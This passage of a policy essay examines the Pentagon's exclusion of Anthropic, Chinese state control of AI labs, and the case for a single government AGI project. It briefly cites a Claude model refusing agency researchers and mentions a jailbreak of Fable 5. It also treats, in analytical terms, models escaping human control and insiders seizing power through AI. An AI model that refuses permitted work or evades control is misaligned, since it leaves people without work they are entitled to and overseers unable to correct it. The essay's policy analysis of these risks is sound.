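| Position going into December 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation is in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a model already running on a military system. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin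 did not order the department to buy Claude, and she accepted that it could choose any vendor.

Hegseth had told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, but government lawyers had already said the designation did not cover contractors' work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could even use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told it not to.

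The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit gave the department more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority considered only whether Hegseth's judgement had been reasonable, and decided that it had. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. A refusal during combat could cost lives even if the company meant no harm.

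Some of this evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The only complaint about an operation that Lin examined was a remark by an unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that he did not object to that use. But the appeals court also had an argument that did not depend on either incident. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every lab trains its models and could in theory update them, so the department would have a similar legal case against any of them.

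The two courts agreed on more than their rulings suggest. The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked bad motives, and the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this should have decided the case because the second law also requires malice. The courts' main factual disagreement was over what had provoked the government. Lin thought it was Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals majority thought it was the refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. If the majority is right, a company that says nothing publicly during its negotiations could still be excluded for refusing a clause.

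On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November. Morse expected the court to grant it, because the full court had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

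Meanwhile, the department was replacing Claude. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael told CNBC in November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader account than the one in the court record. Neither is one of the two uses that Anthropic refused, although a ban on autonomous weapons could affect both.

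### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it published principles stating that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, this list is longer than Anthropic's.

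It seems odd that the department would punish one company for limits it accepted from another. One possible explanation is that the limits differ in practice. A contract may ban surveillance outright or only where the law already does, and a model might help pick targets without "directing" the weapon. It also matters who decides whether a particular use breaks the rule. Amodei thought OpenAI's terms were weaker. In an internal memo that The Information published, he called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had just taken Anthropic's place. Alternatively, the terms may have been much the same and the department may have objected mainly to Anthropic's attitude, which would fit Lin's findings.

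OpenAI's description of its own contracts is not independent evidence of what they require. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so other labs that signed afterwards presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause in some form. They could still add technical safeguards or negotiate exceptions, but they would find it harder to claim that a lawful use was prohibited.

### Should a vendor be able to refuse?

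Hegseth argued that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations, and that such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company also knows much less than the government about a secret operation. And an army that depends on dozens of suppliers could hardly plan a campaign if each had its own list of acceptable missions. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made a narrower claim, quoted by WFMD, that the military needs full access to any model it has built into its sensitive systems.

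However, a company that refuses to sell its model isn't vetoing the model's use, because the department could go to another company, as Hegseth pointed out, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. Requiring only that uses be "lawful" also provides less democratic control than it seems to. The executive's own lawyers often decide in secret what the law permits, and Congress may never have considered what AI makes possible. This argument is strong for surveillance, where the government would be using the technology on the people it answers to. It does less to justify a company's ban on autonomous weapons, because armed forces routinely decide for themselves which weapons work well enough to use.

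Anthropic had two reasons for refusing, and they need separate answers. The first was reliability. A developer has seen its model fail in ways a buyer may not think to test for, so its warning deserves a lot of weight. But the department runs tests too, and it may reasonably use an imperfect system if the alternative is worse, such as an exhausted soldier or no defence at all. This objection should also end once the model passes suitable tests.

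The second reason was moral. People can usually decline work they think is wrong, and it would be strange if they lost that right by becoming good at building AI. This argument is persuasive while the state has other suppliers. But if the only three companies with frontier models all refused, a few executives would be setting the country's defence policy. The same right would protect a company with worse scruples, such as one that refused to let its model help defend an ally where it had no customers. These risks are a reason for public rules on what happens when the state has no other supplier, but they don't justify punishing one company when a competitor is ready to sign the same day.

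Another position is that Congress should decide. It could forbid mass surveillance by AI or set conditions for autonomous weapons, and the rules would apply to every vendor and to the department itself. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Such a law would address Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives and Anthropic's complaint about outdated statutes. But Congress may take years to act, while models change within months. Congress would also have to rely on the executive branch to disclose secret uses, and it might authorise what Anthropic refuses to do. Even if a law settled which uses are legal, a company might still object to one of them.

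Congress seems best placed to set the rules on surveillance, which is mainly a question of citizens' rights. The reliability of weapons depends more on testing, so requiring independent tests would probably do more good than a fixed list of permitted systems. Whether autonomous weapons make a catastrophe more likely is a separate question. Until such rules exist, letting a vendor decline and the department buy elsewhere is a tolerable compromise, as long as another supplier is available.

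### Do company promises survive state pressure?

Anthropic kept its two bans despite an ultimatum, a presidential order and the loss of its military contracts, which is evidence against the assumption that a lab will give way as soon as a government insists. But Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. An analyst who looks only at the two bans will miss how much else the company was willing to allow.

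Anthropic's refusal to break its promise also did little to limit the government. The department had a new supplier within hours, and if the report about the Iran war is right, it kept using Claude after the talks failed. The refusal gave Anthropic no power over what the military did with other companies' models. Scenario writers who rely on a careful company to restrain a government should explain why the government couldn't go to a less careful one.

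This is only one case, and several of its features might not recur. Anthropic could afford to refuse. It warned that the government's measures might cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, but it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November, according to Adevărul. A smaller lab that depended on defence work might have signed. Publicly known disputes are also a biased sample, because a company that quietly drops a restriction has no reason to sue, and outsiders may never hear about it.

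The government never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the bans would have survived a binding order to supply an unrestricted model. When the Commerce Department did issue a binding order over Fable 5, Anthropic objected but complied within hours.

Claude was also replaceable. The Cairo Review predicts that if frontier models become central to targeting, logistics or cyber operations, the state will demand assured access and the right to override a company's limits. Mythos is the closest thing to a test of this prediction, and officials responded by seeking Anthropic's cooperation. But they mainly wanted Mythos to find flaws in software, which Anthropic was happy to help with. A harder test would be a model that the military considered essential but whose developer refused the use the military wanted.

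The outcome may also change how other companies behave. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could let the government use a law traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in its way, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. When Anthropic refused in February, it didn't know whether a court would allow the law to be used this way. Unless the full court reverses the ruling, the next lab to refuse will know that the department can exclude it without proving that the lab meant harm.

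## How does the Chinese state control its AI companies?

According to the essay in The Cairo Review, Beijing can coerce a private company far more easily than Washington can, but China's AI industry still depends on private and partly private firms that compete hard with one another, and the government doesn't seem to have better models of its own. The essay therefore calls it partly true and mostly misleading to assume, as many people in Washington do, that Chinese AI labs are already arms of the state or that Beijing could make them so overnight. McFaul and Bresnick, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, believe that the commercial labs develop the country's most capable models (*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*).

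### The instruments

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. These requirements give officials a say over what the public can use, but they don't cover a model that a lab trains and uses only internally. Officials therefore wouldn't learn of a sudden advance inside a lab through registration alone.

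The state also controls AI companies through data rules. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news site InternetUA relayed a report that the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI over their handling of user queries involving Claude. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, draft export rules published that October would bar a company from exporting a model trained on China's "core data", and would usually require a licence to export one trained on less sensitive "important data", even if the data never left the country.

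Party channels are harder to observe. The Communist Party's constitution requires a branch in any organisation with at least three party members, including private companies. A branch may pass instructions to managers or do little more than hold meetings, so its existence is poor evidence of who makes the decisions. Leaders can also deal with founders directly. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi Jinping at a symposium in February 2025.

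The state also influences AI companies through its spending. China's current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, tests of models, and a national system to monitor and distribute computing power. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned firms is pressing them to invest in computing and work with AI developers. A lab that is short of chips or hopes to sell to a state-owned bank has good reason to follow official priorities even without an order.

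Officials can also influence which chips a lab uses. McFaul and Bresnick report recent guidance meant to limit the use of foreign chips. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump has said Beijing broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted them to develop their own. If he is right, Beijing put national industrial policy ahead of the labs' access to useful hardware.

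### Steering instead of seizure

The Cairo Review calls China's way of controlling its AI companies "state steering". The government sets the direction and the limits, and uses permits, contracts and infrastructure to keep companies within them, but the companies' ownership doesn't change and they still compete. On this reading, the official slogan "self-reliant and controllable" requires China to depend less on foreign technology and to keep decisive systems governable, but doesn't require the state to own those systems.

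The author's central claim is that China has less need to formally seize AI companies because it already has these instruments. An American president who wanted similar control would have to improvise the legal basis, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Beijing can usually start from an existing permit, contract or relationship.

Events in 2026 support the claim and suggest that "steering" understates the state's control. Beijing made Meta unwind a $2 billion deal to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. By May, some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. InternetUA, relaying Bloomberg, reported in September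 that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of certain executives.

On 16 October the government proposed banning exports of six AI technologies and requiring licences for another 17. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a large model's core technology, including its weights, could need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's leading models. These controls are still a draft, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect the same day. It applies when a company sells technology abroad, licenses it to foreign users or passes into foreign control, so the ministry should learn of any future sale like that of Manus before it happens. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warns that the range of activities companies must register is still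 unsettled.

None of these measures changed who owned a lab. That is consistent with the theory of steering, but so would be almost any tightening of control short of expropriation. The theory would be hard to defend if Beijing took over a lab that was already doing what officials wanted.

### What heavy control would cost

A state takeover could make China's AI labs less useful. The labs need elite engineers, foreign customers and enough freedom to try ideas that a ministry would not have chosen. A lab that lost its best people and spent its time reporting to officials might fall behind even with privileged access to state computing resources.

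Foreign use matters to Chinese labs because most of them publish their models' weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Luong thinks publishing weights helps Chinese labs stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. An export ban on weights would break this cycle.

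The October draft suggests that officials know this. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through application programming interfaces, the usual way for a foreign business to use a model that runs on the developer's servers. The American order against Fable 5 cut off this kind of customer. The commerce ministry also promised automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for authorising overseas use, according to a social media account that is affiliated with state television and was trying to reassure the industry. The account is quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state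 media says*.

Still, Beijing accepts some of these drawbacks. The travel rules may push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to keep. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, so the draft's size threshold would soon cover ordinary flagship products. The need for talent and customers seems to affect how Beijing controls the labs more than whether it does. That need may also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research.

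### Do the labs work for the military?

Some American officials contradict the Cairo Review's statement that there is no evidence of deep involvement by Chinese labs in the military industry. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this went beyond open-source access to its models (Taipei Times (2025)). The distinction matters because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) could use DeepSeek's published weights without any cooperation from the company.

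The allegation is weak as public evidence because the official was anonymous, outsiders can't examine the intelligence behind it, and it supported the US government's case for restricting chip sales. The same official claimed that DeepSeek shared user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and tried to get restricted chips through shell companies, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. Even if the claim about chips is true, it shows that the company evaded American rules, not that it served the army.

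There is much better evidence that the PLA wants to use the models. McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of its AI-related procurement documents and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for software to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a training range for cyber operations that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". These documents are direct evidence of demand, but they don't prove that anyone delivered a working system. McFaul and Bresnick say that public documents can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

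The contractors are often companies that build on another company's model. The Jamestown Foundation found that private firms won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computing hardware based mainly on Huawei's chips. Such a company could install DeepSeek's published weights without help from DeepSeek's engineers. The scale also looks modest so far. BusinessWorld reports that Reuters journalists saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had found. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles and say the more compact V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

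Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is the widest survey of suppliers, covering 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned firms or defence-linked research institutions. But of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts, 243 reported no state ownership. These 243 won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions, though the state-owned firms' contracts were worth over four times as much on average.

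This is strong evidence that the PLA buys from private companies, but much weaker evidence that it buys from frontier labs. "AI-related" here includes drones, virtual reality and smart manufacturing. The data also exclude secret contracts and end just before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. The clearest link to a well-known AI developer is iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. iFlytek sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives.

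"No evidence" of deep military involvement is too strong a claim for Chinese AI companies as a whole, because of iFlytek. It is more defensible for labs such as DeepSeek if deep involvement means building special military versions of their models or sending staff to work inside an agency, as Anthropic reportedly has at the NSA. But the lack of public evidence should count for less in China, because much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's military work comes from its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and a Chinese lab is very unlikely to sue the PLA. A Chinese lab also could not easily refuse a request from the army, so its distance from the military today is a poor guide to what it would do in a war.

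### When Beijing might go further

The Cairo Review lists five developments that could lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- A lab becomes indispensable but resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model contributes to a disaster, such as a serious cyberattack or large-scale unrest.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, perhaps over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing.
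- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still relies on companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
- Labs come to depend on foreign computing or capital in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

Even then, the author expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and limits on foreign use before expropriation. Some of this has begun without an obvious emergency. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) links these efforts partly to concern about American models such as Mythos. Beijing may already think the condition about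 foreign labs is nearly met.

Scenario writers tend to imagine a simpler form of control. In *AI 2027*, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and gathers its best researchers around one company. In reality, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were still rivals in autumn 2026, although a secret programme could exist alongside them. China centralises in the scenario because a country short of chips gains by pooling them, but the Cairo Review argues that a merger would destroy the competition that made the labs good. While progress depends on many people trying different ideas, Beijing probably gains more by steering rival companies. Pooling becomes more attractive once AI systems do the research and computing power is the main limit.

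### How partial control looks from abroad

According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts treat the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that the US government will not let a lab's values override national security. They can also cite the former NSA director on OpenAI's board. American analysts often describe Chinese labs as effectively nationalised.

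Each side has real evidence and infers too much from it. Anthropic reportedly helped the NSA with cyber operations against China while suing the NSA's parent department. An analyst in Beijing would think the company obedient or independent depending on whether they knew only about the cyber work or only about the lawsuit. Similarly, DeepSeek's name in a PLA tender may mean that the company is a military partner, or just that a contractor downloaded its publicly available model.

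After the US government added more Chinese firms to its list of "Chinese military companies", MOFCOM (2026), China's commerce ministry, announced export restrictions on ten American entities in June. China also took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement. A state that expects its firms to be treated this way has a reason to keep its AI labs under closer control, and its rival can then cite that control as further proof of militarisation.

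Some of the alarm about Chinese AI labs is justified, since both Chinese and American security services want AI for attacking foreign networks. But the military's use of a lab's models does not show that the lab works mainly for the military. A company that publishes its weights makes them available to the Pentagon as well as the PLA, which a weapons programme would be unlikely to do. If Beijing stopped its labs from publishing their best models, American analysts would have more reason to worry than a military tender gives them.

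## Would one government-led project be safer than several companies?

As far as outsiders can tell, neither the US nor the Chinese government had merged its country's frontier labs into a single project by December 2026. Some people think the US government should. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that it "might be better" if the government built AGI, though he didn't think it likely.

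The developers of a very capable model might lose control of it, a hostile state or a terrorist group might steal it, or a few people might use it to rule everyone else. Putting all the work in one project probably makes theft harder and tyranny easier, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a single project is safer, depending on which risk they fear more.

### Four arrangements

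| | Several private labs | One private lab under state supervision | One national project | An international project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | High, both at home and with foreign rivals | Low at home | Low at home, but foreign rivals may speed up | Low among members, but others may still race |
| Security of the weights | Uneven, with several targets to defend | One main target, under state security rules | Full state protection for a very tempting target | More staff and sites to vet, but members can split the weights |
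| Safety effort | Labs may compete on safety or cut corners | Time to slow down, if the state insists | Time to slow down, if the leaders want to | Time to slow down, and members can demand it |
| Accountability | To courts, regulators and customers, with rivals watching | To courts and regulators, with few rival experts | To elected leaders, and to the legislature if secrecy allows | To member governments, and to voters only indirectly |
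| Concentration of power | Lowest, unless one lab pulls far ahead | High, but divided between company and state | Highest | High, but divided between states |

Most opponents of a single project would accept several private labs under firm supervision, which falls between the first two columns. Public ownership doesn't require merging the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), the government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it considers bad for citizens. The companies could keep competing, though the government would have great influence over all of them as a shareholder.

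### Forethought's doubts about a single project

A single Western AGI project would have no Western competitors, so it would be under less pressure to rush. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this benefit might be small, because teams inside the project could still race one another and regulators could restrain several labs without merging them. Competition can even improve safety, because labs have a reason to look for faults in their rivals' models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

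A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Forethought thinks the size of the American lead matters most, because a country that is far ahead can pause without being overtaken. Pooling chips might lengthen that lead by speeding up American development, which could reduce racing later. But China might centralise in response, and do it more efficiently. Bureaucracy and a shortage of new ideas might slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had presented the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, even with a longer lead.

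It is also uncertain whether centralisation would improve security. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the state, but it would attract earlier and more determined attacks. If it grew bigger than all the separate labs combined, it might also have more people and buildings for spies to target. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have a stronger motive. The government could also provide or require strong security at several labs.

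Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would fall further behind those who controlled it. It would probably work more closely with the government too, because several labs would have to share the president's attention. A law could reduce these risks by requiring the project to let other companies sell its models, or by limiting its right to lobby. But a monopoly would share its models only while that policy lasted, because it would not need customers to survive as competing labs do.

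Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. This guess depends mainly on two judgements. The first is that nobody has yet designed checks that would still restrain the project once it had enormous power. The second is that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent, which Forethought admits is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who puts that chance at 40 percent could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour one project, provided that centralisation would substantially reduce the danger.

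Forethought disagrees with advocates who say that centralisation is inevitable and that people should therefore work on making it go well. Rising training costs will leave fewer labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A state can also be heavily involved in AI without merging the companies, as the US government was in 2026.

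### The case for state control

The argument from numbers treats every AGI project as another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose that each of five labs has a 5 percent chance of building a system that escapes human control, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one lab does so is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent

A single project with a 5 percent risk would be far safer. The labs' risks aren't really independent, though, because they hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways. If all five shared a fatal flaw, five labs would be hardly more dangerous than one. The single project might also be more careless than any of the labs, but in this example it would have to be over four times as dangerous as each of them to lose its advantage.

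Seth Herd makes a similar argument for government control in general. If fewer organisations had AGI, there would be fewer reckless releases and fewer people who could order an AI to strike first for the sake of a religious or political vision. He thinks governments are usually more patient than companies, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But he also worries that government control could make the race more hostile and let dangerous people gain power, and he hasn't decided whether it would be good overall.

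A national project limits proliferation only among the organisations the state can govern. It doesn't stop a lab in another country from developing similar systems, or recall weights that a company has already published. It helps most if frontier AI is too expensive for anyone else to develop, or if other governments impose similar limits.

A separate argument for a government-led project is public accountability, because the companies' decisions could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Limited liability makes this worse, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that limited liability is justified only when insurance or regulation covers the harm a company might do to others. Nobody could pay compensation for the end of humanity, as a chemical plant can after an explosion, so the state has to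 act beforehand through licences, independent tests and the authority to stop a dangerous activity. This is a powerful argument for requiring companies to get permission, but a regulator could do all of this without owning a lab.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, goes much further. He says that a few oligarchs hold a weapon of mass destruction, and that the government should seize their companies without compensation. He sees this as a question of sovereignty that the public must win. He cites a bill promoted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. People outside the labs can't tell whether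 such warnings are sincere or meant to raise share prices.

Ackerman is somewhat unfair to Anthropic's bill, because a threshold for blocking a model isn't permission to cause every smaller harm. But it is strange that companies can run a risk their own staff describe in this way while the public has so little say. Inspectors with access to the labs could find out whether the warnings were justified, so this part of his argument doesn't require seizure. His chosen instrument, the Defense Production Act, no longer lets the government requisition property, and even if Congress restored that power, the president would exercise it. Ackerman objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the "Security State", yet a seizure on defence grounds might hand them over to it completely.

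A civilian public body could avoid some of this danger. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that in 1921 Henry Ford tried to buy government factories at Muscle Shoals and lease the dam there, promising cheap fertiliser and a million jobs. Congress turned him down and later established the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which expanded public control of the region's electricity. The TVA shows that public ownership doesn't have to resemble the Manhattan Project. But it would be harder for a public AI project to be open about its work, because an AI system, unlike a dam, can be copied by spies.

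The last argument for state control is that a government can stop AI development. A company that pauses loses customers to its competitors and still has to pay for its data centres. Common Dreams, citing press reports, says that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about $414 billion (80 percent) of it. A state could absorb such a loss, and it could order every developer in the country to stop at once.

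But the ability to stop development is useful only if the government is willing to stop. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in September 2026 the heads of both companies supported slowing development so that safety work could keep up, and that President Trump rejected the idea because of competition with China. The companies kept building despite what their heads said, but a national project at that time would have answered to a president who wanted to go faster than the executives said they did. Advocates of state control can reply that voters may choose a more cautious president, whereas they can't choose Sam Altman's successor at OpenAI. That is true, but voters might have to wait up to four years.

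### The case against

Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that markets are a process of discovery, in which companies try different products and technologies and everyone learns from the ones that fail. If the government owned AI companies, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical solutions to develop. He would address the risks and the distribution of wealth through broad taxes and general regulation.

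His argument applies to safety research as well as products. Nobody yet knows which methods will keep a highly capable model under control, and a single project might commit to the wrong one. It could fund several competing safety teams, but they would all depend on the same director. The main weakness of the argument is that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. The industry can learn from a failed office assistant without much harm, but a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone.

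Thierer also rejects minority stakes and profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. His objection goes too far for stakes like the government's 10 percent of Intel, which CoinGape reports came without a board seat. Trump told *TIME* that he "might" take similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection applies much more strongly to Sanders's plan, because it includes votes and the power to block decisions.

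Reason suggests that today's AI leaders may fade as Facebook did. In the 2010s, many politicians thought Facebook would stay dominant unless the government intervened, but then teenagers moved to other services. The comparison is reassuring if AI remains an ordinary industry, but less so if AI systems do the research that produces their successors, because the leader's advantage could then grow by itself.

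A government project might also struggle to attract the best American researchers, as Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) warns. The government could reduce the problem by hiring a company to do the work, as it does with fighter aircraft, so that researchers kept their employer and salary. But people who object to the president or to military uses would object to working for a contractor too. They would also have no competing Western lab to join, so threatening to resign would give them less influence over managers than it does now.

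Secrecy would greatly weaken a government-led project's accountability to the public. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and even they learned little. Vice President Harry Truman didn't know about it until after President Roosevelt died. An AGI project kept this secret would be accountable to voters in theory, but they wouldn't know enough about it to hold their leaders accountable.

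*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes an internal audit office to examine how the project manages risk, in addition to ordinary government oversight. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, so that the people managing the risks would not also be measuring them. The project would have plans ready for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These would be improvements, but the auditors would still work for the organisation they were auditing. If its director were trying to seize power, the auditors would need the right to go straight to Congress or a court.

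Private companies have more outsiders watching them than a merged project would. For example, Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It had the expertise to find the jailbreak and customers of its own to worry about. A merged project could invite academics and allied governments to test its models, but it could also withdraw the invitation. However, competitors can test a model that a company sells but not one that it uses only internally, so any of these arrangements would need inspectors.

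### Bostrom's shareholders

Bostrom proposes "open global investment," in which one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments worldwide, including rivals of the United States. A single country might be allowed to own up to about 20 percent. Different classes of share could carry different voting rights, and the most powerful classes might be reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI.

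The host government would still regulate the company. It could ban an unsafe product, vet technical staff, or stop the development of more advanced models until they met a safety standard. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom would like these promises written into laws and treaties. The company could make the promises harder to break by placing data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending a signal.

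The model works with one company or many. If there is only one, the government might help it buy its competitors or deny them chips. Having many is close to the present situation. Bostrom doesn't favor either version, because the choice depends on whether AGI is an ordinary technology, for which competition is healthy, or one so dangerous that the leader must be free to slow down.

He prefers this model to nationalisation mainly because it relies on property law, which is old and well tested. Wealthy and powerful people who owned shares would have a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. Foreign governments could share in the profits and decisions, so they would have less reason to race or to sabotage the project. The company would raise its own money and could start without waiting for a treaty. Power would also be divided, since the company and the state could each obstruct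 the other.

Bostrom also argues that a national project would be less fair than it appears. It would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same share and close to 1 if one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

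Internazionale's *L’impero statunitense colpisce ancora* (2026) makes the related complaint that, with American public stakes in AI companies, data centres can move abroad and use other people's land, water and electricity while the dividends go to Americans. This criticism applies to Sanders's plan as much as to Altman's offer of a 5 percent stake, and it supports Bostrom's view that ownership by one nation isn't the same as ownership by the public.

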